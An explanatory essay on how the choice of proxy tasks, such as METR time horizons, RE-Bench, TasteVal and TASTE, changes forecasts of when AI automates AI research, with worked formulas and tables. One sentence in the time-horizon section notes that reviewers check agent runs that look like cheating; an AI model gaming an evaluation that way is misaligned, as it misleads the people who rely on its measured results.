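# How the choice of proxy tasks affects forecasts of AI automation of research and development

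## What a proxy task is and why forecasts of automated research need one

AI research and development (AI research, for short) is the work of building better AI systems: having ideas, writing code, running experiments and training runs, analysing the results and deciding what to do next. AI systems already do a growing part of this work. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Forecasters want to know when AI systems will do the rest, because each generation of systems could then build the next without waiting for people. Chan and colleagues think years of advances could then happen in months.

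Nobody can observe full automation before it happens, so a forecaster who wants a date today has to measure something else. A proxy task is a task that testers can give an AI system now, and whose result serves as evidence about the date of the event the forecaster really cares about. Writing a program to a specification, for instance, can stand in for the work of a whole research staff. Forecasters have had little choice in this, according to Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026): full automation is so hard to measure that direct evidence of progress towards it has been scarce. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI trends.)

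### Agents, benchmarks and baselines

Most of the systems tested are language-model agents. A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a code editor and a command line, so it can try something, read the result and continue for many steps.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets testers compare systems with one another and over time. Scores alone don't show how hard the tasks are for people, so some testers hire skilled people to do the same tasks and record how well they do and how long they take. This record is called the human baseline. Whether AI systems beat the baseline can depend on the length of the tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a benchmark of AI research engineering on which agents beat humans at two-hour tasks but had lower success rates than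 humans at eight-hour tasks. Chan and colleagues now say the best systems can do research tasks that take experts hours to days, so the task length at which humans start to do better has probably increased.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. For each benchmark it tracks, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating general capability to expected score, and this curve is flat at both ends. With invented numbers, three equal steps in capability might raise the score from 50% to 88%, then to 98%, then to 99.8%, so the last step barely changes the score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models drafted most of this survey, which the RAND Corporation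 published, and human researchers checked and revised it.) Most of the benchmarks that a five-year forecast starts from will therefore saturate before the five years are over.

### The five links of a forecast

Every forecast from a proxy has five links, whether or not the forecaster writes them down:

1. a target milestone, the event whose date the forecaster wants;
2. a proxy, which someone can measure now;
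3. a trend in the proxy, with a view on whether its pace will hold;
4. a threshold, the value of the proxy at which the forecaster takes the milestone to have arrived;
5. an allowance for what the proxy leaves out.

All five appear in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model from a small group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios. The milestone is the automation of coding. The proxy is the length of the programming tasks that agents can complete, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. The group first extends METR's trend as an exponential, guesses what task length would correspond to the milestone, and then adjusts the trend for factors such as slower growth in computing power. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, then made the allowance by hand, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to account for mistakes in the model that he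 could not name and possible shortages of training data. The group says that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

Forecasters use several milestones with similar names, so the milestone needs as much care as the numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as existing once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's model uses a more exact definition, under which an AI working on its own with 5% of the company's computing power could do as much of today's coding as the human coders could do without AI.

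Besides coding, research requires setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results, a skill that forecasters call research taste. To reach the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, an AI must qualify as an Automated Coder and, using 1% of the company's computing power, match the research taste of a human staff in which everyone is as good as the best. A company at that point would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario that the group published in 2025, used the same name for a harder milestone, in which the AI had to do the best researcher's job 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. Its dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher therefore refer to a different event from the dates in later forecasts.

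Full automation means that AI systems do all the work, though the wording varies between forecasts. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, means a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, and he gives that a chance of 60% or more by the end of 2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) stops at 99%, and in its model the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. The last 1% matters because the people doing it would still limit the overall speed, whereas Clark's version has no people doing any of the work. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole goes 1/(1 − *f*) times faster, or 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%.

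### What one changed link does to the date

Here is an invented case. In January 2027 the best agent completes half of a set of programming tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. That length has been doubling every four months. A forecaster wants to date the replacement of a company's programmers, guesses that this requires an agent able to complete tasks of 2,048 hours (about a working year), and adds eight months because real projects are less tidy than test tasks. Write *P* for the present length, *T* for the threshold, *d* for the doubling time and *a* for the allowance. Then

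waiting time = *d* × log₂(*T*/*P*) + *a* = 4 × log₂(2,048/16) + 8 = 4 × 7 + 8 = 36 months,

and the forecast is January 2030. The table changes one link at a time.

| Change | Waiting time | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36 months | January 2030 |
| Proxy: messier tasks, at which the same agent manages only 4 hours | 44 months | September 2030 |
| Threshold: eight working years in place of one | 48 months | January 2031 |
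| Trend: doubling every six months | 50 months | March 2031 |
| Allowance: two years | 52 months | May 2031 |
| All four together | 96 months | January 2035 |

No single change is extreme. Their separate delays add up to 50 months, but making all the changes together delays the forecast by 60 months, because a slower doubling time also lengthens the extra doublings that the harder tasks and the higher threshold require. The formula has no number for the milestone itself, so a forecaster who switches from replacing programmers to replacing researchers has to guess a new threshold and probably a new allowance.

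Real models can be more sensitive than this toy model. METR's note highlights one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets whether each doubling of task length is easier than the one before. Changing that parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes only the trend, and METR's note expresses doubt that task length is defined well enough to determine the parameter's value.

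### The families of proxy

Forecasters have tried six broad kinds of evidence.

- Inputs: the forecaster extends the growth of computing power, data or energy up to the amount that an automated researcher would supposedly need.
- Benchmark scores: the forecaster follows results on fixed tests, singly or in combination, up to a level that seems to match the milestone.
- Task length: the forecaster follows the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.
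- Measured speed-up, or uplift: the forecaster estimates the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a stated kind of work, where 1 means no effect, and extends its growth.
- Revenue: the forecaster extends the earnings of AI companies, as the AI Futures Project did in December 2025 when it took about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031.
- Expert judgement: the forecaster asks informed people for a date or a probability and leaves the weighing of evidence to them.

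Each family is weak at a different link. Computing power has a long and well-documented trend, but Epoch AI points out that forecasters have nothing firmer than "vibes" for estimating how much of it would match the world's best researchers. Revenue has the same problem with its threshold, and its trend also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies set aside for customers. Uplift has nearly the opposite weakness. The AI Futures Project came to prefer it in its later 2026 update because forecasters are less uncertain about what speed-up corresponds to an Automated Coder than about what task length does, but task length is much easier to measure. Expert judgement combines all five links in one answer, so when two experts disagree, an outsider can't tell which link they disagree about.

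Unlike ordinary scores, task length has no upper limit, so *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents it as METR's answer to saturation. But someone has to build the longer tasks and pay skilled people to do them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worried in December 2025 that the rising cost would make METR almost entirely stop measuring by 2027.

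The Epoch Capabilities Index is a different way around saturation. It gives each model a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, 41 of them in the version that Epoch AI described in mid-2026. The method, as Epoch AI explains, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. In outline, a model of capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* has an expected score of

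1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* is the steepness of that benchmark's curve. Models that have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one show how far apart the two tests lie, so the scale can continue after the old test has saturated.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which lets forecasters roughly convert between the two proxies. They still have to guess what score an automated researcher would get. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index, like the benchmarks it combines, can overstate what a model can do if developers tune the model for particular benchmarks. Because the index measures general capability, a model that excelled at research engineering and little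 else could also score low.

### Task relevance and public salience

Two properties of a proxy task are easy to confuse. Task relevance is how well success on the task predicts success at the research work it stands for. Public salience is how well known the task is, and so how much attention developers and forecasters give it. Chess had enormous salience in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but the match was very little help in predicting when a research laboratory would be automated. Monitoring a training run and fixing problems as they emerge, which is on Epoch AI's list of research tasks, has high relevance but low salience. Companies that train large models depend on this work, but few people outside them have heard of it.

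Small differences between tasks can considerably change how relevant they are to automated research. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model, which a benchmark can include, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code without a clear criterion of success. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives an expected 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 for agents on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the expected horizon is something more like hours or days. Whether the longer figure helps forecast the date of automated research depends on how much of research is easy to check, which the benchmark itself can't determine.

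A benchmark's prominence can also make it a worse proxy. Baack et al. (2026) observe that model builders still highlight benchmark results even though recent work questions whether common benchmarks reflect real-world performance. When customers and journalists look for a score, developers have a reason to train for it, and the score can then improve faster than the ability that made the task interesting. Forecasters also have a reason to favour familiar tasks, because the data already exist. Epoch AI uses the term "streetlighting" for extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

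## Choosing tasks that represent research work

Forecasters who don't want to extrapolate from whatever is easiest to measure can choose tasks for two other reasons. A task may resemble research work. For example, AI engineers spend time repairing broken training code, so an agent that can repair it can do part of their job. Or scores on a task may correlate with performance at research, which makes the task useful even if it looks nothing like research.

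### What a correlation can show

Tests chosen for correlation can be very short. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues guessed that agents need persistence, dexterity and adaptability before they can finish long tasks. They wrote simple tests of these traits and compared agents' scores with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems from GitHub. An adaptability test that draws on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at *r* = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect positive linear correlation. Three other tests correlated at above 0.8. One test takes only about ten steps, yet its scores correlated strongly with those of many tests that take hundreds.

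This is good evidence that the adaptability test ranks current agents in roughly the same order as SWE-bench, but weaker evidence for anything beyond that. If eight agents took both tests, an observed correlation of 0.95 would, by the usual approximation, be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.74 to 0.99. If researchers try several tests, the best result is probably partly due to luck. Brown and colleagues also built a model that predicted SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large error bars, and they suggest testing more agents.

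The main problem is that newer models are better at nearly everything, and testing more agents wouldn't fix that. Law exam scores would probably correlate with SWE-bench scores too, but that wouldn't show that programming depends on legal knowledge. A stricter test would compare models of similar general capability to see whether those with higher proxy scores also do better at the target.

SWE-bench is itself a proxy, and nobody can yet compute a correlation with automated research. A forecaster who relies on correlation has to assume that the relationship seen among current agents on programming problems will hold at capability levels no agent has reached. Judging a task by its resemblance to research doesn't require past scores, but the people making that judgment are often the ones who built the test.

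### RE-Bench

METR chose the tasks in *RE-Bench* (2024) to resemble research work. The suite has seven environments, each a small research-engineering problem with a starting score to improve on and automatic scoring. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Neev Parikh of METR, sorts the problems into making programs faster, lowering a model's loss (its error in predicting text) and raising a model's win rate.

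| What the agent has to do | Measure | Start | METR's reference solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | Share solved of 175 unseen problems | 0% | 13% |
| Turn the small model GPT-2 into a chatbot by reinforcement learning | Win rate against two other versions of GPT-2, with another model as judge | 54% | 85% |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent its words) | Loss | 10.5 | 2.8 |
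| Speed up a fine-tuning script without changing its behaviour | Running time | 272 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Speed up a small program that adds up long lists on a GPU, the type of chip that trains AI models | Running time | 4.76 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Predict the best settings for a training run from runs at most a fiftieth of its size | Combined score for loss and prediction error | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Build a text predictor without using division or exponentiation | Loss | 7.64 | 4.6 |

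Seconds and percentages don't average, so METR rescales each result to put the starting solution at 0 and the reference solution at 1:

normalised score = (score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score).

For the fine-tuning script, the raw score is the natural logarithm of the running time, which is 5.61 at the start and 4.54 for the reference. An agent that halves the time to 136 seconds gets a raw score of 4.91 and a normalised score of about 0.65. Each further halving adds 0.65, so an agent can score above 1.

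Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts at seven tasks by 61 experts as a human baseline. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. A forecaster could have used the same tasks to argue that agents were far ahead of people or far behind them, depending on the time limit. The 32-hour comparison, which was the least favourable to the agents, was probably the most relevant because research projects take months.

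METR researcher joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, recalls that agents' scores kept rising with extra attempts, though he and his colleagues had expected the gains to stop fairly soon. Progress within a single attempt usually levels off, but agents can typically see their score as they work, so a simple program can run many short attempts and keep the best one. This method requires a score, and a researcher choosing a direction for the next year can't try a hundred directions and keep the best, so some of what helps agents on RE-Bench won't help them with that choice.

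Agents have improved greatly since 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a compilation of METR's later run logs, gives success rates of 45% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures count each run as a pass or a fail, so they aren't comparable with the normalised scores or the human results. But 97% leaves almost no room for improvement, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. Forecasters who use RE-Bench as the starting point for estimating when R&D will be automated now have to add harder tasks.

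### What the practical requirements remove

Practical requirements limit how representative a benchmark's tasks can be. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) started from 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, planning to withhold each paper's method and see whether agents could find one as good. Their filters removed surveys, analyses and theory, papers without public code or data, and work that needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory, which left 90 papers. They then chose five by hand, looking for objective grading, scope for creative solutions and experiments that finish in a reasonable time. They wanted depth more than breadth, so some of the other 85 may have been usable, but the filters had already removed theory and large-scale training.

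Automatic scoring excludes work whose quality people disagree about, such as choosing a research question or interpreting a surprising result. Requiring a self-contained setup excludes work that needs large computing clusters or depends on colleagues. Garikaparthi and colleagues compare ResearchGym with 25 other benchmarks. The largest memory requirement they list is about 640 GB, the capacity of eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which is far less than companies that train leading models use.

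Testers leave out long projects because human baselines for them are too expensive. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models design experiments, each expert attempt cost an average of $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour. At that hourly rate, three months of one expert's work (about 500 hours) would cost nearly $60,000 before computing costs, and a tester would want several attempts at every task.

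A suite also needs tasks on which scores can keep rising. Jaffe and Sherburn required that an expert could do far better than a naive solution within 40 hours of computing on one GPU, and that the best achievable score was far above expert performance. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude research that looks like a failure for months before it works, and research whose useful result is that an idea doesn't work.

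These filters mostly make the tasks easier than research, but tight budgets or stopping early can also make agents look less capable than they are. joelbkr points out that agents in WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, spend a few dollars per run on tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour. In PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a language model, but several stopped after two to four. A benchmark can therefore understate how well agents can do its tasks, even if success on those tasks overstates how close agents are to automating research.

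The choice of tasks matters a lot even among those that pass the filters. On ResearchGym, an agent built on GPT-5 improved on the methods it started with in only 1 of 15 runs, although that one run beat the published solution. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 was similarly unreliable on ResearchGym, but the same model passed 62% of its RE-Bench runs. The comparison is rough because the two suites use different software and criteria for success. The gap probably has several causes, including the need to find a new method on ResearchGym.

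### Starting from the job

Another way to judge resemblance is to ask researchers what their work involves and then look for tests that cover it. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI. They described a cycle of creating hypotheses, designing experiments (including writing and debugging the code), running them and analysing the results. Planning took little time but determined the value of the work that followed, while engineering and debugging took much of the working week.

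The interviews suggested that writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate. High-level planning and the analysis of results looked harder, because they require deep reasoning about new situations. Opinions were mixed on detailed planning and on making existing systems more efficient.

Owen also showed the researchers two test tasks. In one, an agent had to change how a model handles attention (the mechanism that relates words to one another) and then retrain and evaluate it. In the other, it had to find a timing bug in GPU code. Five of the eight researchers said that agents able to do work like the first task would significantly speed up research, and six said the same of the second. Sceptics thought the tasks too simple. Some descriptions of the working week implied that such agents could do the work that fills half of a researcher's hours, which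 would make the work as a whole go at most twice as fast.

For the following five years, two of the researchers expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. The two most optimistic predictions look closest so far. Two years after the predictions, Jaffe and Sherburn could leave the programming in their study to an agent that worked from written descriptions of experiments, at least for experiments that fit on one GPU.

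Epoch AI published a much finer list of tasks in June 2026. It modelled the list on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations, whose descriptions are too broad to give much detail about AI research. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts might plausibly become automatable at very different times. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, and each task is rated for how far current AI automates it. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large chunks of the task under close human direction, and 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, which it calls quite subjective.

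One category, called Run, shows how much the benchmarks miss. It has three groups of tasks:

- monitoring training and evaluation runs, and getting them back on course when something goes wrong;
- keeping large clusters of hardware healthy and busy;
- keeping the systems that serve customers stable and fast.

RE-Bench covers the first group only slightly, in that its agents have to notice when their own small training runs fail. TasteVal comes somewhat closer, because a model can watch an experiment's measurements and cancel the experiment midway. Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's recent models, typically cancelled experiments only for programming faults. None of RE-Bench, ResearchGym and TasteVal has a task on keeping a cluster healthy. Two of Owen's interviewees stressed the importance of organising training across many machines, but nobody suggested a concrete test for it. RE-Bench's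 GPU task is relevant to the speed of a service that customers use, but it doesn't test whether an agent can restore the service after a failure.

The list has its own problems as a proxy. If a forecaster tracks the share of tasks rated 5, splitting one automated task into ten would raise that share without any more work being automated. Epoch AI also notes that some tasks may disappear (AI systems doing research may not need to write each other summary memos, for example) and that AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

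### Tests of research judgement

All eight of Owen's interviewees expected automation over the following five years to focus on implementation rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Engineering benchmarks provide little evidence about those harder parts, so several groups have tried to test research judgement directly.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026, tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that experts get 77%. Models scored from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable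 5 the highest. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly.

Some of the failures may be easy to fix. Models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on a subset of only 18 pairs.

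A more serious difficulty is that the experts barely agreed with one another. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when only judgements made with strong confidence were counted. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. Some disagreements came from misreading, but 23% came from different expectations about what would work and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. For a typical pair of proposals, there may be no expert consensus for a model to predict.

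Experts can also agree and be wrong. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites studies in which expert researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ideas in blind comparisons. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared. A model that predicted the original ratings perfectly would have learned what experts like to read, which is only part of knowing what will work.

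In some tests, models predict which published papers will gather citations fastest. Citations are probably a reasonable measure of influence among published papers, but a poor measure of the quality of everyday decisions inside an AI company. They seem objective, but they also depend on fashion, the laboratory's reputation and how easily others can reuse a method. An experiment that stops a company from wasting a large training run may be extremely valuable and never be made public. A model's training data may also contain hints about which papers became famous.

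Running the experiments avoids some of these problems. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, forecast their results and ranked them. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three other model instances judged the results. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of its five in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well, since the ranking's advantage was only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The judges found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, so the models could produce worthwhile experiments even though they were not clearly good at choosing between them. There was no human baseline, so we can't tell whether a person would have chosen better.

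Results on TasteVal are much more favourable. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, and the same coding agent does the programming for both models and human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much GPU time each needs to reach the same score. If the best expert attempt takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks and had a multiplier of 2.3 on the other seven, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

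A forecaster who used TasteVal would conclude that AI has already overtaken experts at designing experiments. One who used TASTE would find that the best model is little more than a third of the way from guessing to expert performance. Newer models explain only part of this gap, since Claude Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE but had a multiplier of about 1.1 on four of the TasteVal tasks. The tests differ in subject, but I suspect the larger difference is feedback. TasteVal lets a model try something, see a score and try again, while TASTE requires a judgement with no results to learn from.

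A test that withheld the score from models weakly supports this explanation. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told models that a hidden score existed but not how to compute it. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The human experts could see the score while they worked, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't.

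TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick one worth solving. It doesn't seem to require much originality either. Among 540 of the models' final submissions, a model used as a classifier found none with a genuinely new component, and it found none among the human submissions.

Even within TasteVal, the pace of progress depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert, regardless of compute used, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

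A model's final score and its multiplier can change by very different amounts because progress on a task usually slows down. In a hypothetical case, an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 10 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that needs all 40 hours to reach 0.95 has a multiplier of 0.25. A better model that reaches 1.00 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.05 has a multiplier of 4. From the first model to the second, the final score rises by about a tenth and the multiplier sixteenfold.

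## From task results to a date

TasteVal's doubling times are too far apart to give a forecaster a clear date, so a unit that keeps its meaning as systems improve is helpful. METR measures time horizons by how long skilled people take to do a task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for 12 hours.

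### One model's time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 66 new short tasks, RE-Bench, and HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks. METR's January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. All of them have success criteria that a program can check.

For most tasks, METR first pays professionals to do the work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For times of 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the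 ordinary average is 5. Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length.

Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR now makes six runs per task, compared with around eight in the data that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. Reviewers check any runs that look like cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results. It is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. An agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* is

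1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*s*),

where *H* is the agent's 50% horizon and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. For any other success rate *p*, the matching length of task is

*t* = *H* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*s*).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to *s* = 1. On the same curve, it has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

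A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. On METR's older suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would probably help mainly with that last group.

### The trend across models

The table lists horizons for some leading models. The first five come from METR's January 2026 release, before METR corrected a fitting mistake in March. The last comes from Planned Obsolescence, a blog where Ajeya Cotra of METR writes.

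| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

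To get a trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ *H* = *a* + *b* × (release date).

The doubling time is 1/*b*. Two models are enough for a rough check. The increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 7.7 doublings in 1,059 days, or about 138 days per doubling. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted METR's results for leading models since 2023 and got 129 days, with a 95% interval from 102 to 154.

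The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year of the trend. On the new suite, METR found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It found 196 days for the period since 2019, using older estimates for the three earliest models.

The choice of tasks also affects the date. For the January release, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and is shorter on the new one, which brings a milestone eight doublings away forward by about nine months. METR re-estimated fewer models on the new suite, which may explain part of the difference, but it thinks the new tasks probably also have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

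METR also changed the software that runs its agents. On the old tasks, it measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 122 minutes with one system and 164 with the other, while GPT-4o went from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The intervals overlap heavily and the average effect was small, but a 20% lead for one model over another is still much too small to be meaningful.

### The date formula

With *H* for the current horizon and no allowance, the earlier waiting-time formula becomes

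date = start + *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. METR counts 167 working hours in a month, so reaching month-long tasks from there would take log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings. Reaching tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours would take log₂(2,000/12) = 7.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
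| 3 months | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |

These dates show when AI systems would reach a given task length, at 50% success on METR's kind of task, if the trend held steady. They are calculated from that assumption and are not a forecast.

Malo and colleagues also extended the trend, and their line reaches the work-month in September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. Their doubling time is close to four months, but their date differs from the one in the four-month row, mostly because their line has a lower starting point. It passes through roughly 7.5 hours in February 2026, well below the figure for Opus 4.6. Starting from Opus 4.6 with their doubling time gives June 2027.

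The line is probably the better starting point if the latest record is partly luck, but it is too low if progress has accelerated. When Malo and colleagues fitted the line only to models released before late February 2025, all eight leading models released later beat its predictions, by a median factor of 3.6. Their interval is also too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

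Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations extend METR's trend since 2024, in which task length doubles about every three months. At that rate, a task length of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to about 7,700 hours by June 2028, or nearly four working years, so "months-long" is more cautious than the trend alone implies. Doubling every four months would give about 1,500 hours, or nine working months. Requiring a success rate above 50% would also shorten the tasks, but Chan and colleagues don't state a rate.

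Extrapolating from tasks to projects requires a bigger assumption than using either doubling time. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that extrapolating METR's chart dramatically overstates the length of research task that agents can complete inside AI companies.

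### The same formula with other tasks

All these dates rest mainly on software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed enormously between domains. Much of the data was less robust than in the original study.

METR's January 2026 note on the method's limitations reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons in visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at perceiving what is on the screen. According to Epoch AI, when the best models in 2025 had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, leading systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds.

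If the current horizon is half as long, it needs one more doubling to reach a given task length. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter needs 5.3 (log₂ 40) to 6.6 (log₂ 100) more doublings, which adds 21 to 27 months at four months each. The four-month row gives May 2027 for a month-long software task, so a month-long task in visual computer use would come between February and July 2029.

This assumes that the gap was still the same size in February 2026 and that both horizons double at the same pace. Agents may have closed some of the gap since METR measured it. But if the horizon in visual computer use doubled only every seven months, the date would be May 2031 at the earliest.

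How much of this delay applies to AI research depends on the milestone. An agent can read the measurements from a training run as numbers rather than from a chart, so poor vision may hardly slow its coding. But to replace its whole research staff, a company would need agents that could do every necessary task, including the ones with the shortest horizons. The average horizon across many kinds of work could look long enough while agents were still years behind on one essential kind.

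Chess shows how badly a forecaster can go wrong by choosing a single domain. Epoch AI describes an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess computers of the early 1990s already have horizons of hours or days, and modern ones have horizons of decades. The analysis relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human working time, and nobody has measured how well people play when they have ten years to think. Some researchers used to see chess as highly relevant to building general AI, so they could have chosen it as a proxy in good faith and concluded that machines would soon do days of human work in other fields.

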